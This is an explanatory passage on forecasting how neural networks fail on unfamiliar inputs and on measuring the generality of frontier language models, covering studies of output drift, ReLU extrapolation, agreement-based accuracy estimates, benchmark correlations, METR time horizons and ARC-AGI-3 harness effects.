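Here *L* is the loss and *yᵢ* are the correct answers to the *N* training examples. For an ordinary classifier, *c*\* is the frequency of each label. If 60% of the training images show cats, 30% dogs and 10% birds, the best constant answer is 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% bird. Its average loss is 0.90, compared with 1.10 for giving each animal a third.

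A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, which is the sum of a part that depends on the image and a fixed number called a bias. Suppose the biases are ln 6 for cats, ln 3 for dogs and 0 for birds, and that a clear picture of a bird adds 5 to the bird score. If blurring weakens this signal, the probabilities change as follows:

| Added to the bird score | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
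| 5 (clear picture) | 4% | 2% | 94% |
| 2.5 | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| 1 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues found that activity in a network's later layers shrank as they rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs. Those layers respond mainly to the few directions in which training images vary, and unfamiliar images lie partly outside those directions. When they set the activity at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the constant that minimises average loss on the training data.

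The drift appeared on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. Some of the networks also output an uncertainty estimate, which rose, so the outputs weren't simply shrinking towards zero. The evidence from text is weaker, because for product reviews the researchers tested only reviews that the classifier had got wrong.

However, digits altered deliberately to fool a network pushed its answers further from the constant, as did speckled noise on photographs of faces. Blurring the same faces had the expected effect. The face network, which estimated age, guessed higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

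Where the drift does occur, developers can use it to make a network cautious. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming the same class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best single response to give every image is to decline. A network trained to predict these rewards declined more often as images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier never declined because its training hadn't included that option.

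### Straight lines beyond the data

Numerical predictions can fail in an equally regular way. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Far from the training data, such a network's predictions follow a straight line in any direction from the origin.

One unit is enough to show why. Take an input at distance *t* from the origin in a fixed direction *v*. A unit with weights *w*, bias *b* and output weight *a* contributes

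*a* · max(0, *t*(*w*·*v*) + *b*)

If *w*·*v* is zero, the unit's contribution is constant. Otherwise, once *t* exceeds |*b*| / |*w*·*v*|, the term *t*(*w*·*v*) is larger in magnitude than *b*, so the expression inside the brackets no longer changes sign. The unit then contributes either zero or *a*(*w*·*v*)*t* + *ab*, which is a straight line in *t*. The sum of many such contributions is also a straight line.

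Suppose a network learns to square numbers from 0 to 3 by using three units:

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) + 2 max(0, *x* − 1) + 2 max(0, *x* − 2)

A network trained to square numbers gives 0, 1, 4 and 9 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, all correct. Above 2 it computes 5*x* − 6, so for 10 it gives 44 instead of 100. Someone who knows this formula can calculate the error before testing the network.

The derivation shows only that the predictions eventually follow a straight line. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions. They also proved how quickly it happens for a two-layer network under idealised conditions, including infinite width.

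A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is a straight line, but only if its training data cover every direction. Networks did much worse when one input had been constant in training or some inputs had always been positive. Other kinds of unit produce differently shaped errors. For example, networks built from tanh units, whose outputs level off, extrapolated well only when the target levelled off in the same way.

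Outputs drift towards a constant in one study and follow a line that can rise forever in the other. These findings are compatible because the studies change the input differently. Xu and colleagues make it ever larger in one direction, whereas blurring or rotating an image changes its content but keeps the pixel values in their usual range. A forecast therefore has to start with the kind of shift in the input.

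### Estimating the drop without answers

When networks' accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on familiar data, the fitted line predicts how much accuracy will drop, but fitting it normally requires labels for the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* replaces accuracy with agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, which can be measured without labels.

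The rate at which two networks disagree sets a lower limit on their average error. Wherever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 30% of new images, their average error is at least 15%. There is no matching upper limit, because both networks can give the same wrong answer.

To get an estimate, Baek and colleagues compared many pairs of networks on familiar and shifted data. They found that when accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same one:

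*Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data)* ≈ *a* · *Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)* + *b*

*Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data)* ≈ *a* · *Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data)* + *b*

As before, *Φ⁻¹* converts a percentage into standard deviations of a bell curve. A developer can find the slope *a* and intercept *b* from how often several networks agree with each other, then use them to estimate one network's accuracy on unfamiliar data from its accuracy on familiar data. For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clear photographs has a *Φ⁻¹* of 1.645, so the estimate for foggy ones is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, or about 88%. The line fitted to actual accuracies gives about 87%.

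A refined version of the method had the following average errors, in percentage points:

| Shift | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Satellite images from other years and places | 1.3 |
| Photographs with artificial fog | 1.5 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt set of small photographs | 3.9 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 5.0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 5.5 |

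In the last two cases, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely, so a developer can check whether agreement follows a line before trusting the estimate. Another method, based on the networks' confidence, was slightly better on the rebuilt ImageNet, with an error of 1.1 points, but was wrong by about 12 points on the slides and the wildlife photographs.

The check can fail. If several networks had all learned to tell stars from moons by position, they would still agree after the shapes moved, and the method would predict no drop in accuracy. Baek and colleagues found the pattern by experiment and can't yet explain it. The pattern also seems specific to neural networks, since the two lines had different slopes for older kinds of classifier.

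### Warning signs inside the network

An easier way to get warning of a failure is to check whether a new image lies far from the training images in the network's internal activity. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* reports that one common distance measure works very well for some image models and poorly for others that seem similar. An unfamiliar image also isn't necessarily difficult for the network. Kang and colleagues point out that a test set containing only one type of training image is easy to distinguish from the full training set, yet the network may handle it well.

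Other researchers have looked for signs in the training data alone. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, from 2025, found that image networks transferred worse to new classes when they had squeezed each familiar class into fewer dimensions. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested this idea at length. They treated the network's activity for all the images of one class as a cloud of points, and used a formula for how many dimensions a simple classifier needs to separate *P* clouds:

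*N* = *P* · *D* / (*Ψ* · (1 + 1/*R*²))

*D* is the effective dimension of the clouds, and *R* is their spread. The utility, *Ψ*, is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than separating them requires. A smaller *D* makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but the network may have discarded variation that distinguishes new classes. Similarly, someone who sorts vehicles only into cars and lorries can ignore details that identify the make.

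The researchers trained networks on ten classes of small photographs until every network scored 88–95% on new photographs of those classes. They then froze each network and fitted a new final layer for 100 other classes. Both low *D* and low *Ψ* predicted poor results on the 100 classes, while accuracy on the original ten was a weak and inconsistent predictor.

For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues took 20 public ImageNet designs, each available with older and newer parameters. The newer parameters always had higher ImageNet accuracy. Where *D* and *Ψ* gave a clear result, they used it to predict which version would do better on nine other sets of images. These predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%.

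That contrast makes the geometry look more predictive than it is. In all but one of the designs with full published results, the geometry favoured the older version. Always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, so measuring the geometry added only seven correct predictions, all from one design. The controlled experiments are better evidence, but even in them the method did not extend to blurred or noisy images of familiar classes, for which ordinary accuracy was the best predictor.

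Similar work has begun on language models. *Lossy Superposition* uses the directions that represent concepts in a model to predict which pairs of concepts the model will fail to combine. Pairs whose directions were nearly at right angles combined reliably, and the paper attributes failures in other pairs to interference between the two concepts.

### Common tasks and likely answers

A language model's errors also depend on what was common in its training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. It should do better, too, when the correct answer is likely text, even if the task has only one correct answer.

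One clear example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu", and a shift of 2 turns it into "ecv". Puzzle books and web forums mostly use shifts of 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least 50% with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with each of the remaining shifts. A shift of 2 is no harder to undo than a shift of 3, so difficulty can't explain the gap between them.

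The same contrast appeared in other tasks:

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers is a useful control because ascending and descending order appear about equally often in web text. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so reversing an order isn't hard in itself.

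To test the effect of the answer, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of shuffled, unlikely words. They explain this with Bayes' rule:

*P(answer | coded text)* ∝ *P(coded text | answer)* × *P(answer)*

A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would give every wrong answer a first factor of zero. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, the second factor matters too. Suppose the first factor, based on the letters, is 5 times larger for the correct sentence than for a wrong one, but the second is 100 times larger for the wrong sentence because it is more common in ordinary text. The wrong sentence then comes out 20 times more probable.

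This also gives a rough forecast of the style of the errors, though not their exact words. They should read like plausible English. For example, when given a sentence about something not being planned, encoded with a shift cipher that moves each letter 12 places, GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

But frequency doesn't fully predict performance. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text, which they couldn't inspect, may have contained a different mixture. They also chose tasks on which they expected errors and asked for answers without a chain of thought. They claim that rare versions are harder for models, not impossible.

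### What reasoning models changed

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering. The model did much better than earlier ones, and improved most on rare versions of tasks, such as joining the second letters of words. But it still made more errors when the task was rare or the answer unlikely.

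A chain of thought should help with shifted letters, because a model that writes out the alphabet and shifts each letter in turn relies less on which sentence sounds right. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o correctly decoded a message with a shift of 6 after listing how each letter changed, but when asked to encode one, it skipped that step and got the answer wrong. With a shift of 12, its best score on ordinary text was 36%. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which generates better instructions for a task, improved results most on the less common shifts, possibly because its instructions explain what to do at the end of the alphabet. It also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its low setting.

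All these models now have stronger successors. A model that decodes every message correctly would show no effect of frequency on accuracy, even if it still had the same bias. Frequency is therefore a better predictor of which questions a model is more likely to get wrong than of how many it will get wrong.

### Equal scores, different failures

Forecasts based on ordinary test scores are limited because training can produce many networks that score equally well but behave differently on other kinds of data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

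On the tissue slides, networks with the same score at familiar hospitals differed by up to about 45 points at a new one. Any forecast based only on the familiar score will therefore be wrong by more than 20 points for either the best network or the worst.

Chou and colleagues report a similar case, in which two networks scored 79.3% and 79.7% on ImageNet but 44.3% and 23.0% when fitted with a new final layer to recognise types of aircraft. The networks differed in size and training method, so a developer might have expected different results. In the controlled experiments, however, changing only settings such as the learning rate also produced networks with similar scores on familiar classes and very different scores on new ones.

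More information can narrow the range. Estimates based on agreement on unlabelled slides were within 5.5 points on average, but making them required slides from the new hospital. Brown and Young predicted which objects their agents would pursue, but only after testing hundreds of similar agents.

The predictable failures depend on things a developer can check beforehand, such as label frequencies, the type of unit in the network or how common a task is in web text. A classifier will probably lean towards the most common training labels when an image is blurred, a ReLU network will continue a curve as a straight line beyond the training data, and a language model that answers without written reasoning will do worse on unusual versions of familiar tasks. Developers can often also estimate the drop in accuracy to within a few percentage points if they have unlabelled examples of the new inputs.

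Researchers can't predict in the same way which of several rules a particular network has learned when those rules fit the training data equally well. They discovered that speckled noise raises a network's age estimates for faces only by testing it, and they found a weakness in the Go program KataGo by training another program to beat it. For failures of this kind, a high score on familiar data can't replace testing the finished network under the conditions in which people will use it.

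## How general are the abilities of the strongest models?

Frontier models train on a huge range of subjects. Outsiders can neither control nor fully inspect that training, so they have to judge how general the models are mainly from test scores.

### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a general factor, *g*, contributed to all their marks. Language models show a similar pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.96.

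Principal component analysis can summarise such a pattern. Researchers put all the benchmarks on the same scale and look for the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. If every pair of *p* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the share of the total variation that this first component explains is

*share* = (1 + (*p* − 1) *r*) / *p*

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first principal component explains 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. This share would be 20% if the five tests were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. It would be 90% if every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.875.

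Other studies give different shares, partly because they use different benchmarks. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that one factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40–50% in typical studies of people. They did not call it artificial general intelligence, because their tests covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues needed three components to explain about 97%. The research organisation Epoch AI used a more varied set of benchmarks, including video and computer use, and reported in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first component explained about half. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from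 similar models, which may have made the results look more uniform than they are.

Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with the three that Burnell and colleagues found in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

The components are useful for prediction, however many there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains how Ruan and colleagues calculated three component scores, *s*₁ to *s*₃, for each of 77 models from seven benchmarks. They then fitted a curve of roughly this form to other tasks:

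*score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*α* + *β*₁*s*₁ + *β*₂*s*₂ + *β*₃*s*₃)))

These curves predicted performance on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks better than curves based on a model's size or the computation used to train it. A model's results on a few tests therefore help predict its results on others, but the curves don't explain why the results are related.

### Correlated scores without transfer

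A common factor can appear even when training in one subject does nothing for another. Suppose that every 1,000 practice problems raise a model's score by 10 points in their own subject and have no effect elsewhere. A developer trains three models on equal numbers of problems in law, chemistry and programming:

| Model | Problems in each subject | Law | Chemistry | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
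| Before practice | 0 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| First | 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Second | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Third | 4,000 | 70 | 60 | 80 |

All the correlations are 1, and the first component explains 100% of the variation, although nothing has transferred. A fourth model trained only on 4,000 law problems would score 70, 20 and 40, which would show the lack of transfer. But developers want to sell models that do everything, so they have little reason to release such a model.

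Epoch AI describes two possibilities, "deep" and "contingent", that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, while in the contingent case the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve each one.

Comparing old models with new ones also strengthens the correlations, since a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any test. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Another paragraph on Epoch AI's page swaps the last two figures, but the difference is small either way.) Epoch AI warns that correlations may be lower between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

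Scores reported in Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* illustrate this. The Vals Index covers work in finance, law, tax and programming, CWE-bench tests the repair of security flaws, and GraphWalks tests the use of very long inputs. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Vals Index | CWE-bench | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9 | 68 | 99.7 |
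| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0 | 67 | 90.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.1 | 68 | 98.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 58.2 | 55 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.0 | 68 | – |

Of the five models, Grok came last on the Vals Index but tied for first on CWE-bench. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is only about 0.1. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the differences between them are tiny, but the general factor clearly separates today's leading models from each other less than it separates them from their predecessors.

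Epoch AI also found a weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were relatively strong at using computers and completing tasks with many steps, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, has concentrated on programming agents. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent view, because the extra work on agents evidently didn't make Claude equally outstanding at mathematics. But transfer could still explain the whole first component, so the second shows at most that transfer has limits.

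### The same model at different lengths of task

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare because one test may simply be easier. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, uses the time that tasks take people instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's basic formula for the chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h* / *t*)))

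where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* measures how much harder longer tasks are for it. With a horizon of 100 minutes and METR's typical *β* of 0.6, a model succeeds on 65% of 50-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer through its screen or a web page. If the factor were 50, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes in programming would have a horizon of two minutes in computer use, and it would complete a computer task that takes a person 100 minutes about 3% of the time.

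Poor mouse control may explain part of this gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. However, models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

Horizons for computer use doubled about as fast as those for programming, but lagged about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. Similar growth in several fields could reflect a rising general ability, or developers working on all those fields at once.

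These figures should be treated with caution because METR estimated many of the human times, and for some benchmarks it had only an overall score and had to assume a value for *β*. The measure also fails where longer tasks aren't much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 81.7% on questions about videos under two minutes long to 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so its horizon would be meaninglessly long.

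METR does not seem to have repeated the comparison with newer models. METR (2026) still states that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects the same across all economically valuable work. Its main measurements mostly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a long horizon there may not apply to nursing or management.

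Ability can be uneven even within one trade. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* describes a test by Partly, a company that sells a specialised model for car repair. The best general model identified the exact vehicle variant for 4 of 20 cars, while Partly's model identified 19. The gap was much smaller for finding the right part, where Gemini 4 Argon scored 63% and Partly's model scored 75%. Partly ran the test itself. Its model also had licensed manufacturers' data that the general models lacked, so the result probably shows a gap in knowledge more than in reasoning.

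### Games without instructions

A better test of generality would use tasks that no one could have trained a model on. The most ambitious attempt is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can take a handful of actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to work out by experiment how to win a level, then use what it has learned on later, harder levels. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols so that factual knowledge helps little.

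The designers also needed to check that the games differed from each other. For a pair of games, they wrote a program to solve each one, then looked for a single program that could solve both. If the single program could be at least 50% shorter than the other two combined, the games probably shared too much. Similar reasoning explains why a network might replace many memorised tasks with one procedure.

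Scores depend on how many actions a player uses compared with people. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so an average person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves.

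### What the harness contributes

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing, but not its private reasoning. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own system for managing memory. It keeps the private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

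| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The network's parameters were the same in both columns, so the difference can't come from what it learned in training. Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the thinking it writes down after each move, so it may have understood the game but left something important out of its notes. With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost perfectly with little extra reasoning. Under the standard harness, it did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because with no reasoning it put more of its thinking into the notes it could keep.

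OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that these settings make the test fairer because it trains and deploys its models with them. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also allows different companies' models to be compared under the same conditions.

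With the Provider Adapter, Astra works under its usual conditions and can learn a new game. The standard harness also requires it to adapt to a different way of remembering, and its score falls by 37 points. Its skill at learning games therefore seems to depend partly on a form of memory familiar from training.

A harness can also have human knowledge built into it. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a general-purpose agent harness scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026, while a harness designed to include as much human intelligence as possible had scored 95.3% in April. The higher score reflects the skill of the people who wrote the software. The two functions that ARC Prize describes for the Provider Adapter, by contrast, involve no knowledge of the games.

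The harness doesn't account for all the recent progress either. When both models used the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored using a different harness.

### New games, or a familiar kind of game?

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few attempts, so this is strong evidence against the claim that frontier models can only repeat solutions they have memorised. Astra also wrote compact notes on object positions and the effects of each control, in a notation it made up during play.

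It is less clear how unfamiliar the games were. The rules of the games used for the official score are unpublished, but the format and 25 demonstration games have been public since March. A developer could generate thousands of games in the same format and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something similar may have happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, which used static grids. In one test, Gemini 3 called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta, the colours those benchmarks use for these numbers, although the prompt didn't mention colours. The model had evidently trained on a lot of material about the benchmarks.

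No comparable evidence shows that Astra trained on similar games. The Decoder calls targeted training a plausible cause of Opus 5's earlier jump, but this is a guess, as Anthropic hasn't explained it. Even after heavy practice, Astra would have to discover new rules in each game, so its success would still show some generalisation. The skill might be limited to small, predictable worlds on a coloured grid. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. However, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as suggesting that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about the time of Astra's release.

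Changing a test can also show how much a ranking depended on familiar tasks. A leading index of model ability recently added many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to the Czech newspaper report *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. Because both the secrecy and the type of task changed, those models may have been trained on tasks like the published ones, or they may be worse at ambiguous questions.

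### The dispute among researchers

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs another AI company, argued in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, but is less capable in later work than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. He suspected that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models score so well on benchmarks but still make elementary mistakes in ordinary use.

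A month earlier, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said that coding assistants had been of little help when he was writing an unusual program because they kept trying to turn it into a more conventional one. This is a believable example of a skill that works best near its training data, but it is one person's experience with models that have since been replaced.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued more generally since the 1990s that neural networks can fail on cases unlike their training examples. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When given an odd number such as 1111, it answered 1110, because it had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. People shown the same examples usually infer that they should copy the whole number. Marcus argues that larger training sets increase the range of cases networks can handle,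 but that the range remains limited. Today's models copy numbers easily, but that doesn't settle whether they learned a general rule or just saw enough cases.

Researchers at the large laboratories tend to reply that earlier reinforcement learning was too narrow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this argument in an early 2026 interview. The first GPT model trained on a limited kind of text and generalised poorly, while its successor trained on a broad sample of the web and could do many tasks that no one had specifically taught it. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as it moves from mathematics and programming to many more subjects. On this view, developers build varied tasks to produce general skill, and don't need a task for everything a user might ask.

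The comparison with pretraining is reasonable but incomplete. Web text covers a huge number of subjects without anyone planning it, whereas someone has to design each kind of reinforcement learning task and a way to check the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that automation works only where a model has enough knowledge of the field and exact feedback. Epoch AI considers developers' spending on practice environments for particular industries better evidence for the contingent view than the scores. That spending doesn't settle the question either, because a developer who expected broad transfer would also want varied environments.

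Astra's results weaken the sceptics' case more than earlier benchmark scores did, because the games require a model to learn from little experience, and Sutskever thought this was where people had the greatest advantage. But Astra had more training before each game than any person could have, and the sceptics' objection is largely about how much training a model needs.

### Separating coverage from generalisation

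It would help if developers published the subjects and task types they used at each stage of training, the number of examples of each, and the results of searches for material similar to the test. They currently disclose far less. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it, the model card for *Gemini 4 Argon* describes only the usual variety of data sources and typical training methods.

Even a full list would only show which tests were unfamiliar. To measure transfer, a developer could leave one subject out of reinforcement learning, train on everything else as usual, and calculate how much of the normal improvement remains:

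*share retained* = (*score without the subject* − *starting score*) / (*score with the subject* − *starting score*)

Suppose a model scores 40% on law before reinforcement learning and 80% after training on every subject. If it reaches 76% when law is left out, it retains 90% of the gain, so most of its progress in law came from training on other subjects. If it reaches only 44%, it retains 10%, so most of the progress depended on training in law itself. The experiment would have to exclude related material such as contracts and tax rules, and use a format the model already knew, so that unreadable answers weren't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Repeating it for several subjects would show which ones support each other. A full-scale run would be expensive, but developers could use smaller models of several sizes and check whether the retained share rises with size.

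Outsiders can do less, but Epoch AI proposes testing whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general factor. It is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret. A partial solution is to write the benchmark after the model is finished and test the model before its developer can respond. The benchmark should have a new format as well as new content, and testers should use both a neutral harness and the developer's own.

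Developers could also publish how many training examples a model needs to learn each new subject. If training makes models more general, the hundredth subject should take far fewer examples than the tenth to reach the same level, assuming the two are about equally difficult. If the number stays the same, the model is still learning each subject separately.
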